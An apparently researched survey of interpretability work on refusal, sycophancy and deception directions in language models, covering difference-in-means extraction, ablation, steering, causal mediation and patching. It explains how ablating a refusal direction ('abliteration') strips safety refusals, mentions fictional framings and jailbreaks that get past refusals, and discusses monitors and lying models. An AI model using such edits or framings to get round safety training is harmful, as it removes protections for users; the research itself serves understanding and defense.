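# What safety-relevant directions in language models encode: the behavior or its upstream trigger

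## Directions, ablation and the question they leave open

Developers train the chat versions of large language models to refuse dangerous requests. They also try, with less success, to train out sycophancy (siding with the user against the evidence) and deception (asserting something false when the model could have given the true answer). To turn a prompt into a reply, a model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. For each of these three behaviors, researchers have found that changing the activations along a single direction while the model runs can weaken the behavior or induce it.

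If ablating a direction changes a behavior, we know that the direction affects the behavior, but not what it encodes. A direction that controls refusal may encode the decision to refuse, or it may encode something the model computes earlier that the decision depends on, such as how harmful the request appears. Ablation would give the same result in both cases.

### The residual stream and its directions

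A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token position it maintains a vector, a list of roughly four thousand numbers in a model with seven or eight billion parameters. Each layer, of which there are about thirty in a model that size, computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. This vector is called the residual stream, and *h* stands for its value at one layer and one position. Attention heads, which are parts of each layer, move information between positions, so the vector at the last position can contain information about the whole request.

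Before a chat model processes the user's words, software wraps them in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Researchers take many of their measurements at the markers between the request and the reply, where the model has processed everything the user wrote but has not yet produced a word.

A direction is a unit vector r̂ that researchers take to represent one variable. The dot product *h*·r̂ gives the amount of that variable in the activations *h*. One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the variable from activations. An accurate probe proves that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The deception direction in *Rift* (2026) separates lies from honest answers with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, adding it to the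 activations of a small Qwen model did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it in deceptive runs did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts.

The other common way is difference-in-means, which *Selective Steering* (2026) calls the most established method. The researcher collects two sets of prompts, A with the property of interest and B without it, records the activations at the same layer and position, and subtracts the averages:

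r = mean(A) − mean(B)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂. The simplest way to compute r uses a single pair of prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the more usual method, which averages over many pairs. Averaging cancels random variation between prompts, but any systematic difference between the two sets stays in r, including differences the researcher didn't intend.

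With a direction in hand there are two standard interventions. Directional ablation removes the component of the activation along r̂ and leaves the rest alone:

h' = h − (h·r̂)r̂

After this step h'·r̂ is zero, so later layers receive nothing along that direction. Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, h' = h + αr, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the effect. Either intervention disturbs the model, and the disturbance itself may change the model's behavior, whatever the direction encodes. The random-direction control checks for this by repeating the intervention with a random direction of equal size. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, ran this control on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. Ablating the refusal direction lowered refusal of harmful requests, but ablating a random direction did not.

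### The refusal direction

Leung was reproducing the experiment that set the standard method for this research. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Set A contained 128 harmful instructions from collections that researchers use to test safety training, and Set B contained 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general dataset of everyday instructions.

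They computed a difference in means at every layer and at every template position after the request, which gave many candidate directions for each model. They then chose among the candidates using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Ablating a good candidate had to stop refusals of harmful prompts while barely changing the model's output on harmless ones, and adding it had to cause refusals of harmless prompts. These criteria select a direction for its effect on refusal, without testing what it represents.

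Arditi and colleagues then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token position while the models answered 100 harmful requests not used to find it. Refusals fell sharply. When they added the direction at the layer it came from, the models began to refuse 100 harmless requests. Ablation worked better than subtracting the direction because harmless prompts have a projection close to zero on r̂, while harmful prompts have a large positive one. Setting the projection to zero therefore brings a harmful prompt close to the harmless value, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can leave the projection too high or push it too low.

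A permanent version of the edit changes the model's weights so that no layer can write along r̂. Hobbyists call this abliteration and have published more than 2,000 models made with it or a closely similar method.

The ablation shows that the direction is necessary for refusal, and the addition shows that it is sufficient, but only for the interventions and prompts in the experiment. Later work has narrowed both claims. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks the model has no means to do. Removing the direction derived from safety prompts ended safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the kinds unrelated to safety, so that direction was not necessary for refusal in general.

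Strong steering along any of the eleven directions made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 92 percent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93 percent of those it should answer. Yet the directions differ a good deal, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones). If that many distinct directions can all cause refusal, the fact that one of them does is weak evidence of what it encodes.

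### What varied together

A deeper difficulty is that the harmful and harmless requests Arditi and colleagues compared differed in at least three ways. The model could represent the harmful requests as harmful. It was also about to refuse them, so its activations at the last template positions reflected the opening words of a refusal. Finally, the topics differed, with the harmful requests concerning weapons and fraud and the harmless ones concerning recipes and essay outlines.

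A simplified case shows why neither intervention can pull these apart. Suppose perceived harm, coming refusal and topic each have a direction of their own, at right angles to the others. Suppose harmless prompts average zero on all three, while harmful prompts average *a*, *b* and *c*. Then

r = a·u_harm + b·u_refusal + c·u_topic

and an average harmful prompt differs from an average harmless one by exactly r. Ablating r̂ sets all three variables to zero on that prompt at once. Adding r to a harmless prompt raises all three at once. If later layers decide whether to refuse by reading only the harm variable, both experiments succeed. If they read only the refusal variable, both succeed as well. Arditi and colleagues saw this: they used "refusal direction" as a name for what the vector does, and allowed that it might represent harm or danger.

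*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found that matching the two sets by topic, the obvious remedy, made the extracted directions much less effective at removing refusals. It contrasted prompts within nine categories, for example requests for help with hacking against questions about defensive security. Directions extracted with these matched prompts never removed more than one of the ten refusals in the test, while those extracted with a general pool of 400 harmless prompts removed all ten at six different layers.

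According to Petrov, topic made up most of the difference, and the remainder was too small for its removal to disturb the model. That can be right only if the size of the edit depends on the length of r. In the formula above the length cancels, and the problem may instead be that a short difference is mostly noise. The experiment used one two-billion-parameter model and ten test prompts per setting, which is too small to show whether the topic component had a causal effect. It is still a warning that the harmless set, which most researchers pick for convenience, shapes the direction as much as the harmful set does. The old contrast is still in use, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) derives its refusal direction from 450 prompts from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and 450 from Alpaca.

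### Trigger or behavior

An upstream variable, or gating variable, is something the model computes before a behavior that helps determine whether the behavior occurs and may affect other behaviors too. A behavior-specific feature is an internal variable that controls one behavior and little else. A direction that controls a behavior could be either, or a blend of both. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) makes the same distinction for refusal in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, arguing that removing refusal with one edit shows how easily it can be removed, but not what information the model used to decide whether to refuse.

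If the ablated direction carried perceived harm, the edited model complies with a request for bomb-building instructions because nothing in its later layers marks the request as dangerous, and it should also be worse at judging whether the request is dangerous. If the direction carried only the decision to decline, the model complies but can still label the request correctly. Researchers have since found a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction in at least some models.

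In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) took the average activation of Llama-3-8B when it was about to disagree with a user, subtracted the average when it was about to agree, and steered the model with the result. Agreement fell by 89 percent on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took. In a standard evaluation, which tests only such topics, this would have been reported as a sycophancy direction. Buchan also tested true statements, such as that the Earth is round, and agreement with those fell by 14 percent from a similar starting level.

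The direction therefore encoded agreement more broadly, and deference to the user was only the part most easily disrupted. Buchan suggests that agreement on matters of taste may be shallower than agreement on facts. A cleaner separation seems possible. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering along a direction for sycophantic agreement barely changed genuine agreement, as we would expect from a behavior-specific feature. Neither result rules out an upstream variable, such as the model's representation of what the user believes.

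Deception is harder still, because researchers usually obtain lies by asking for them. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), steering against a lying direction raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 percent in a model explicitly told to lie. The vector may have encoded making a false statement, or it may equally have encoded the order to make one. If it encoded the order, steering made the model more honest by weakening the instruction's effect, and the same vector might do nothing against a lie that nobody requested. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) describes its role-play vectors as presumably capturing "the desired role and behavior" together. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steers spontaneous and instructed lies separately and checks each against six random directions.

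The answer affects how these directions can be used for monitoring and repair. When a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safety training, suppresses a refusal, a monitor that tracks perceived harm can still raise an alarm, but one that tracks the refusal decision will not. A developer might also ablate a refusal direction to stop a model from refusing harmless requests, but when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the proper refusals disappeared along with the mistaken ones.

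Ablation can also have side effects on tasks unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models and their abliterated versions make 21,600 weekly predictions of whether Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, a task the original models never refused. The edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often, while stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. The study did not include a random edit of the same size for comparison, so the shift could come from removing what the direction encoded or from general damage to the model. Ablation does not harm every ability. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate fell from 0.25 to zero while moral judgment stayed essentially the same (0.73 against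 0.75).

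## How causal mediation can tell a trigger from a behavior

When a chat model refuses a request for bomb-building instructions, at least two internal variables may play a part. Let *h* now stand for a single number, how harmful the model represents the request to be, and *r* for the strength of its signal to refuse. In the simplest causal chain, the prompt determines *h*, *h* determines *r*, and *r* determines whether the model refuses. The variable *h* also affects other outputs. If a user asks the model whether the request is dangerous, for example, the answer depends on *h* and may not involve *r*.

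Removing either h or r breaks the chain and stops the refusal. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) ablated a harm direction in two chat models of seven and eight billion parameters, and refusals fell from about 94 to about 60 percent. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) ablated a refusal direction found with the method of Arditi and colleagues, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 68 to 20 percent. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* concludes that its harm direction marks where the model determines its safety behavior, but ablating a direction that carried only r would also have reduced refusals.

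Statisticians developed causal mediation analysis to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable, called a mediator. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model's refusal was mediated by the concept of toxicity or by a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. They expect a model that relies on toxicity itself to generalize more safely.

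### A toy model with three coordinates

Suppose the residual stream had only three coordinates, h, r and f. The coordinate f marks a framing, such as a fictional wrapper, that gets harmful requests past the model's refusals. The wrapper keeps r at 0 but doesn't hide the harm, so h stays at 1.

| Prompt | h | r | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Framed harmful | 1 | 0 | 1 |
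| Framed harmless | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Difference-in-means on the plain prompts gives (1, 1, 0), a mixture of harm and refusal. On the framed prompts it gives (1, 0, 0), harm alone, because both sides contain the framing and it cancels. Subtracting the framed contrast from the plain one leaves (0, 1, 0), refusal alone. Directly subtracting framed harmful prompts from plain harmful ones gives (0, 1, −1), a mixture of refusal and the absence of framing. In work on sycophancy, a label-swap contrast similarly separates the user's opinion from the act of agreeing.

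This subtraction works only if the framing does not change h. If the framing made the request look half as harmful, the framed contrast would be (0.5, 0, 0) and the difference would be (0.5, 1, 0), which is still a mixture. A researcher can check for this by asking the model to judge how harmful the framed request is.

The order of the layers offers another way to separate the variables. The model computes h before it writes r, so an ablation can come before or after it writes r. In the toy, later layers read r to decide whether to refuse and h to answer a question about harm.

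| Edit to the plain harmful run | Refuses? | Judges the request harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Remove h before the model writes r | No | No |
| Remove h after the model writes r | Yes | No |
| Remove r | No | Yes |
| Remove the mixture (1, 1, 0) after the model writes r | No | No |

Arditi and colleagues ablated their direction at every layer, so their result can't distinguish the effect of early removal from that of late removal. The table also shows that removing h early has the same result as removing the mixture late, but the two removals differ on the framed harmful prompt, (1, 0, 1). Removing h leaves no harm, while removing the mixture leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), with half the harm still present and a negative refusal value.

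Timing is harder to control in a real model because later layers may recompute h from the words of the request, so the researcher has to read h again after the edit. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) does a similar check for steering. It adds a direction specific to one category of harm at a single layer, at the last token of a harmless instruction, then measures how far the activations at all later layers turn toward a general harm direction. The researcher also needs a direction that fits each depth. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* extracts separate refusal directions about 36, 62.5 and 75 percent of the way through the model, and injects refusal at the earliest of the three in its steering experiments.

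### Total, direct and indirect effects

The toy example treats refusal as all or nothing, but mediation analysis measures how much of an effect takes each route. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces one of the method's main definitions to Robins and Greenland, who defined a "pure direct effect" in 1992. This definition helps answer questions such as what share of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) renamed it the natural direct effect and defined a corresponding natural indirect effect.

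Suppose a model's refusal score is Y(h, r) = h + 3r, where r copies h, and h rises from 0 to 1.

- The total effect lets r follow h: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 4.
- The natural direct effect raises h but holds r at the value it had when h was 0: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 1.
- The natural indirect effect leaves h at 0 but gives r the value it would have had if h were 1: Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 3.
- The controlled direct effect raises h while r stays at a value *c* that the researcher picks: Y(1, c) − Y(0, c) = 1 for every c.

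Three quarters of the effect of perceived harm therefore passes through the refusal signal. The rest reaches the output by some other route.

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. When one mediator affects another, as h affects r, researchers cannot in general determine the natural effects through the later mediator from ordinary data, even if they observe the earlier one, according to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025). Statisticians use interventional effects instead, in which they set the mediator to a value drawn at random from its distribution under a given treatment.

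Language models don't have this limitation, because a researcher can run the same prompt under any condition. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this to study gender bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, a total effect of roughly 93 times the starting ratio. To measure the indirect effect of a single neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to its value for "man". To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

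In the linear example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but they may not when the variables interact. Suppose the score is Y = h + 3r + 2hr, so that harm and refusal reinforce each other. The total effect is now 6, while the natural direct effect is still 1 and the natural indirect effect is still 3. The remaining 2 comes from the interaction. The controlled direct effect now depends on the value of r the researcher fixes, and is 1 at r = 0 and 3 at r = 1. Pearl proved that even with interaction, the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. Here, lowering h from 1 to 0 while r stays at 1 changes the score by −3, so the total is 3 − (−3) = 6.

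Interaction also makes ablation and steering give different estimates of r's effect. With this score, ablating r on a harmful prompt lowers it by 5, from 6 to 1, while adding r to a harmless prompt raises it by only 3, from 0 to 3. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effect of r at different values of h. In the extreme case Y = 4hr, the model refuses only when both variables are present. Ablating either one then abolishes refusal, and adding either one to a harmless prompt does nothing. The natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the total effect is 4. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin.

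Interactions can be very large. When Vig and colleagues changed neurons in the largest GPT-2 model one at a time, the separate effects summed to 2.9, while changing them all together had an effect of 225.2. For attention heads, the separate effects summed to within 0.7 to 11.3 percent of the joint effect. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a method that changes one mediator at a time, keeps the others at their original values, and assigns the rest of the total effect, including interactions, to a residual term. The parts then add up to the total even if nobody knows which mediator comes first. This helps when the order of framing and perceived harm is uncertain, but in a case like Y = 4hr the residual would contain the whole effect of h and r, and the order would remain unknown.

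### Interventions that separate the variables

Interchange, also known as activation patching, runs a model on two prompts and replaces an activation in one run with the activation from the same location in the other, to see how the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of storing an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers Paris, the location carried information that can decide the answer. This rules out the possibility that the difference between the prompts affects the output only through other locations.

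A full interchange swaps h, r and f together, so the result depends on the choice of prompts. In the toy example, vectors from the framed harmful and framed harmless runs differ only in h, so swapping them should change the harm judgment without causing a refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) transplants the full residual stream at chosen layers from a prompt that produces some behavior. If the receiving run then shows the behavior but keeps its own content, the behavior is a signal that can be separated from the content.

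The researcher can also limit the interchange to one direction **v**. If *p*A and *p*B are the projections on **v** in runs A and B, patching from A into B gives

patched activation = activation in B + (*p*A − *p*B)**v**

This method uses the same prompts and location as before, plus a direction, and swaps only the activation's coordinate along that direction. The output shows what effect that coordinate can have by itself. If the swap succeeds, the rest of the activation didn't need to change. Unlike ablation, the swap sets the coordinate to a value from a real run. A nested subspace sweep repeats the swap with increasingly large subspaces to find how much of the activation the refusal decision uses.

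Path patching follows a single route between components. *Observable Propagation* (2023) describes its inputs as a clean prompt and a "dirty" one that lead to different behavior. The researcher also picks a sender, such as an attention head that writes h, and a receiver, such as a head that reads h and writes r. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which used the method to work out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, sets out the steps:

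1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the other prompt, and hold all other attention heads at their original values.
3. Record what the receiver would have computed.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with only the receiver set to the recorded value, and measure the output.

Path patching measures the sender's effect on the output through a chosen receiver, excluding routes through other heads on the way. For refusal, the component that writes r could receive a changed h while the component that evaluates harm still received the old one. Pearl had already defined such effects, which he called path-specific, and pointed out that holding variables constant can't isolate them because every variable along the chosen path has to change. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned the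 method into a general way to state and test claims about where in a model a behavior arises.

The most direct way to test whether h comes before r is to steer one while holding the other fixed. The researcher adds the harm direction to a harmless prompt while keeping r at its unsteered value, then adds the refusal direction while keeping h at its unsteered value. If h works only through r, the model will comply in the first run and refuse in the second. A refusal in the first run would show that h can also act by another route. The test requires directions that don't mix harm and refusal. If the supposed harm direction contains some refusal, holding r fixed cancels that part too, and the researcher will overestimate how much of harm's effect passes through r.

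*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) ran a test of this type with directions that affect whether a model gives the correct answer or one suggested in the prompt. For each of 32 prompts it made a normal run, a run with a direction added at an early site, and a third run that also subtracted the resulting shift in the residual stream at a later layer. If Δ is the average change in the margin between the two answers,

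mediated fraction = (Δ with the direction added − Δ with the shift blocked) / Δ with the direction added

Blocking at any middle layer removed essentially the whole effect for all four sources of directions. This confirms that the effect travels through the residual stream, but the result was almost guaranteed, because if the subtraction covers every token position, later layers receive exactly what they received in the normal run. To find out which variable carries the effect, the researcher would have to subtract only the part of the shift that lies along a candidate direction such as r.

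The last method is to measure a second output that depends on h but not on r, under the same edit. If the harm judgment survives, the direction was not the model's only representation of harm. If the judgment fails but the model can still answer unrelated questions, the direction was not purely a refusal signal. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* measures harm judgments and refusals separately, with the same scale of steering for every harm category. However, it steers the tokens of the embedded instruction when it measures judgments, and also steers the template tokens after the instruction when it measures refusals. A difference between the two results could therefore come partly from the choice of tokens. A reply-inversion test, in which a word of agreement means "harmful", guards against confusing the perception of harm with a tendency to say no.

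Researchers also have to test the whole chain, not just its links. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. Similarly, evidence that h changes r and that r changes refusal does not prove that h changes refusal. The inference is safe if all causal influence has to pass through one bottleneck. The whole residual vector may be such a bottleneck, but Mueller sees no reason to expect one in a single neuron, head or sparse feature.

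### The dispute over subspace patching

Interchange along a direction can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input to its output. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. The output therefore comes entirely from unit 3.

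Patching along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the patch appears to succeed completely, even though unit 3 did not change. The variation in unit 1 activated unit 2, which changed the output through a path that no ordinary input uses.

The paper reports the same effect in GPT-2 small, on unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then have John give something to someone. The right completion is the other name, Mary. An automatic search found a direction inside the eighth layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but only by 13.5 percent after the researchers removed the part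 of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, the same removal left a reduction of 127.5 percent, and patching the entire residual stream activation gave 123.6 percent. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model on average switched to the wrong name.

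Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They show that unit 3 also fails the removal test, even though it is the unit that determines the output in the toy model. Part of the direction along unit 3 lies where the output weights cancel, and removing that part leaves the patch with only 20 percent of its effect. With inputs of 1 and 5, the output is 1.8 when it should be 5.

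Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a null result. The model's preference for the right name can halve without changing its answer, as when the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three with an effect of this size could together flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize an experiment on factual recall that trained each direction on a single pair of facts, since such a direction may only return the answer from the source prompt.

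The reply shows that failing the removal test doesn't prove a result false. It is less convincing against another finding by Makelov and colleagues, that the search still found effective directions after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. A direction that works in a layer with random weights can't reveal what the layer learned. The two groups' results and practical advice are similar. Measured by how many answers changed, both found a strong direction in the residual stream (about 70 percent for Wu and colleagues) and almost none in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where all information at a token position has to pass, and checking more than the final output. Wu and colleagues ask for many training examples and separate test examples.

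Most refusal directions are computed from the residual stream as a difference in means. This excludes any coordinate that was the same in both sets of prompts, but it can include one that varied in those prompts and is dormant in others. In the toy, the plain prompts give the mixed direction (1, 1, 0). Patching along it from the framed harmful run into the framed harmless one produces (0.5, 0.5, 1), which contains a refusal signal that neither run had. A researcher who then saw a refusal might conclude that the model was about to refuse the framed request, when the patch had created the signal. To avoid this mistake, researchers can patch each part of the direction separately and compare the result with a full interchange between the same prompts, which in this case would produce no refusal.

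### Compensation, unnatural activations and general damage

Compensation causes the opposite error, in which a variable that matters appears not to. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found backups for refusal too. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a small number of active features, and showed that ablating early features could switch on later, previously inactive ones that then contributed to refusal. If ablating h leaves refusals intact, a backup may have taken over, so the result doesn't prove that h was irrelevant.

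Some compensation can happen without a backup component, because each layer rescales the activations it reads to a standard size, and removing one large part leaves the rest larger after rescaling. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the final rescaling step can make up for about 30 percent of an ablated head's direct effect on average, though the amount varied widely from token to token.

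One control is to hold later components at their original values during the ablation, which shows the effect before anything compensates. Another is to ablate the suspected backup at the same time. Mueller recommends adding a variable where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present, and counting it as a cause if either changes the behavior. This helps when two causes are each sufficient, since removing only one changes nothing. Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where two such causes are active at once, and thought that most effects are additive.

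An edit can also put the model in a state that no prompt produces, such as the refusal value of −0.5 in the toy example. Replacing an activation with its average can do this too. Mueller cites a pair of neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle, so their average is the center, a point that never occurs. Later layers were not trained on such states, so their response may have little to do with normal processing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many standard methods of intervention often push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless or misleading depending on how later layers process the unusual values. The basic control is to compare edited activations with those from ordinary prompts and to repeat the experiment with values from real runs. The paper also adds a training penalty that keeps edited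 activations closer to natural ones. A version of this penalty improved interventions on unfamiliar inputs, but only in synthetic tasks.

Finally, the edit may damage the model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* compares each steering direction with 100 random directions of equal length and with ten directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens, and accepts an effect only if it clearly exceeds both. The token-pair directions help because a random direction may miss everything the model uses. This problem is serious for ablation, because in a space of about four thousand dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of less than 0.02 with any given activation, so ablating it removes almost nothing. This objection applies to the random ablation that Leung used as a control. A fairer comparison would remove an unrelated direction on which the activations have an equally large component.

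The choice of prompts matters here too. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, the refusal rate on harmless requests was 0 percent before the ablation, so it could not have fallen, and it stayed at 0 afterward. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* used a more informative set of prompts when it ablated attention heads: harmful and harmless requests, each with and without a harmless-looking wrapper. These are the same four combinations as in the toy.

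## Harmfulness and refusal read at different tokens

In the toy model, changing the prompts separated perceived harm from the refusal signal. Measuring the same prompts at two different tokens is another way to separate them. Each position in a language model can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, so the last word of a request is the first point at which the model has processed everything the user wrote. The template tokens that follow are the same for every request. If the activations there contain information about the request that was absent at the last word, the model must have computed it after that word.

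Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, that final token belongs to the marker that closes the user's turn. They chose these positions because deleting the template tokens after the instruction made models refuse harmful instructions much less often. The instruction had not changed, so refusal seems to form at least partly at the template tokens.

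### Four groups of prompts

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues looked for requests where a model had done the opposite. They sorted requests without jailbreaks into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The refused harmful requests and the accepted harmless ones gave two reference clusters of activations. For the other two groups, they measured at each layer which cluster the activations were closer to.

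| Group | Nearer cluster at the last instruction token | Nearer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused them. The researchers repeated the measurement at the other template tokens and at the tokens just before the template. Averaged over the middle layers, the last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell on the side matching their harmfulness in every model.

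When models refuse harmless requests, it is often because the requests sound like harmful ones. The refused harmless requests still did not land near the harmful cluster at the last instruction token, which is partial evidence that the clusters there reflect more than alarming words.

Zhao and colleagues point out a weakness in their own interpretation of the last template token. That position might hold a second, mistaken representation of whether the request is harmful. The model would then comply with a harmful request because it had come to represent it as harmless. The clusters would look the same in that case, so they turned to steering.

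### Reply inversion

"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" extracts a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them, so ordinary steering doesn't distinguish the two.

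Reply inversion gets round this with a question to which a judgment of harm and a refusal call for opposite words:

1. Place the request in a sentence, such as "User wants to make a cake."
2. Ask whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it could not.
3. Record the answer without any edit.
4. Add one of the two directions and record the answer again.

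A direction that carries perceived harm should push the answer toward "Certainly". A direction that carries a tendency to decline should push it toward "No". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a harmless and a harmful request:

| Request | No edit | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

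The harmfulness direction caused refusals on ordinary prompts and the answer "Certainly" on this one. A change in perceived harm could explain both results, but a simple preference for negative or affirmative words could not.

The cake prompt is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the model answered "No" before the edit and a direction with no effect would have left that answer unchanged. The bomb prompt is more informative, because the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction had raised perceived harm, the model would have been even more likely to answer "Certainly".

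However, the refusal direction influences the same word used to measure the model's judgment. After the edit, the model may still have represented the bomb request as harmful and produced "No" anyway, or its representation of harm may have changed too. Using neutral answer labels, such as A and B, would help separate these cases, as would measuring the harmfulness direction again after the edit.

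Reply inversion also doesn't distinguish a direction for harm from a direction for harmful topics. A direction that represented weapons and crime in general would also produce "Certainly" if it made a cake recipe look like part of that subject. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, an exploratory study of how such directions form during training, warns that a harm direction can score well on familiar data by picking up superficial wording or structure.

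The researchers posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that "No" is not a refusal. A model that says "No" to a question about harm has answered it rather than declined to, so if steering along the refusal direction produces that answer, the direction might not control refusal at all. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does. In their view, it makes the model produce negative or declining words, and the context determines whether these amount to a refusal or a plain "No". They suggested that fine-tuning teaches models to refuse by producing such words. Asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer no.

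If this reply is right, the refusal direction is close to the output and less specific than its name suggests, since it also affects answers that don't refuse anything. That makes it unlikely to represent perceived harm, but it is still unclear whether a model has a separate internal variable for deciding to refuse.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test in 2026 on newer models and got weaker results. Adding the harm direction reversed 33 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's judgments. An earlier attempt had found no effect because the steering was too small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction at first reversed 23 percent, but in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of equal size, it reversed none and pushed the replies slightly toward "safe". The evidence for the causal claim in these newer models therefore comes only from Qwen.

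### What a low cosine can establish

Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. Two random directions would typically have a cosine below 0.02, so these two overlap slightly but are largely distinct. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar value, 0.16, in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons before it answers. In that model, the harm direction separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations at the instruction token.

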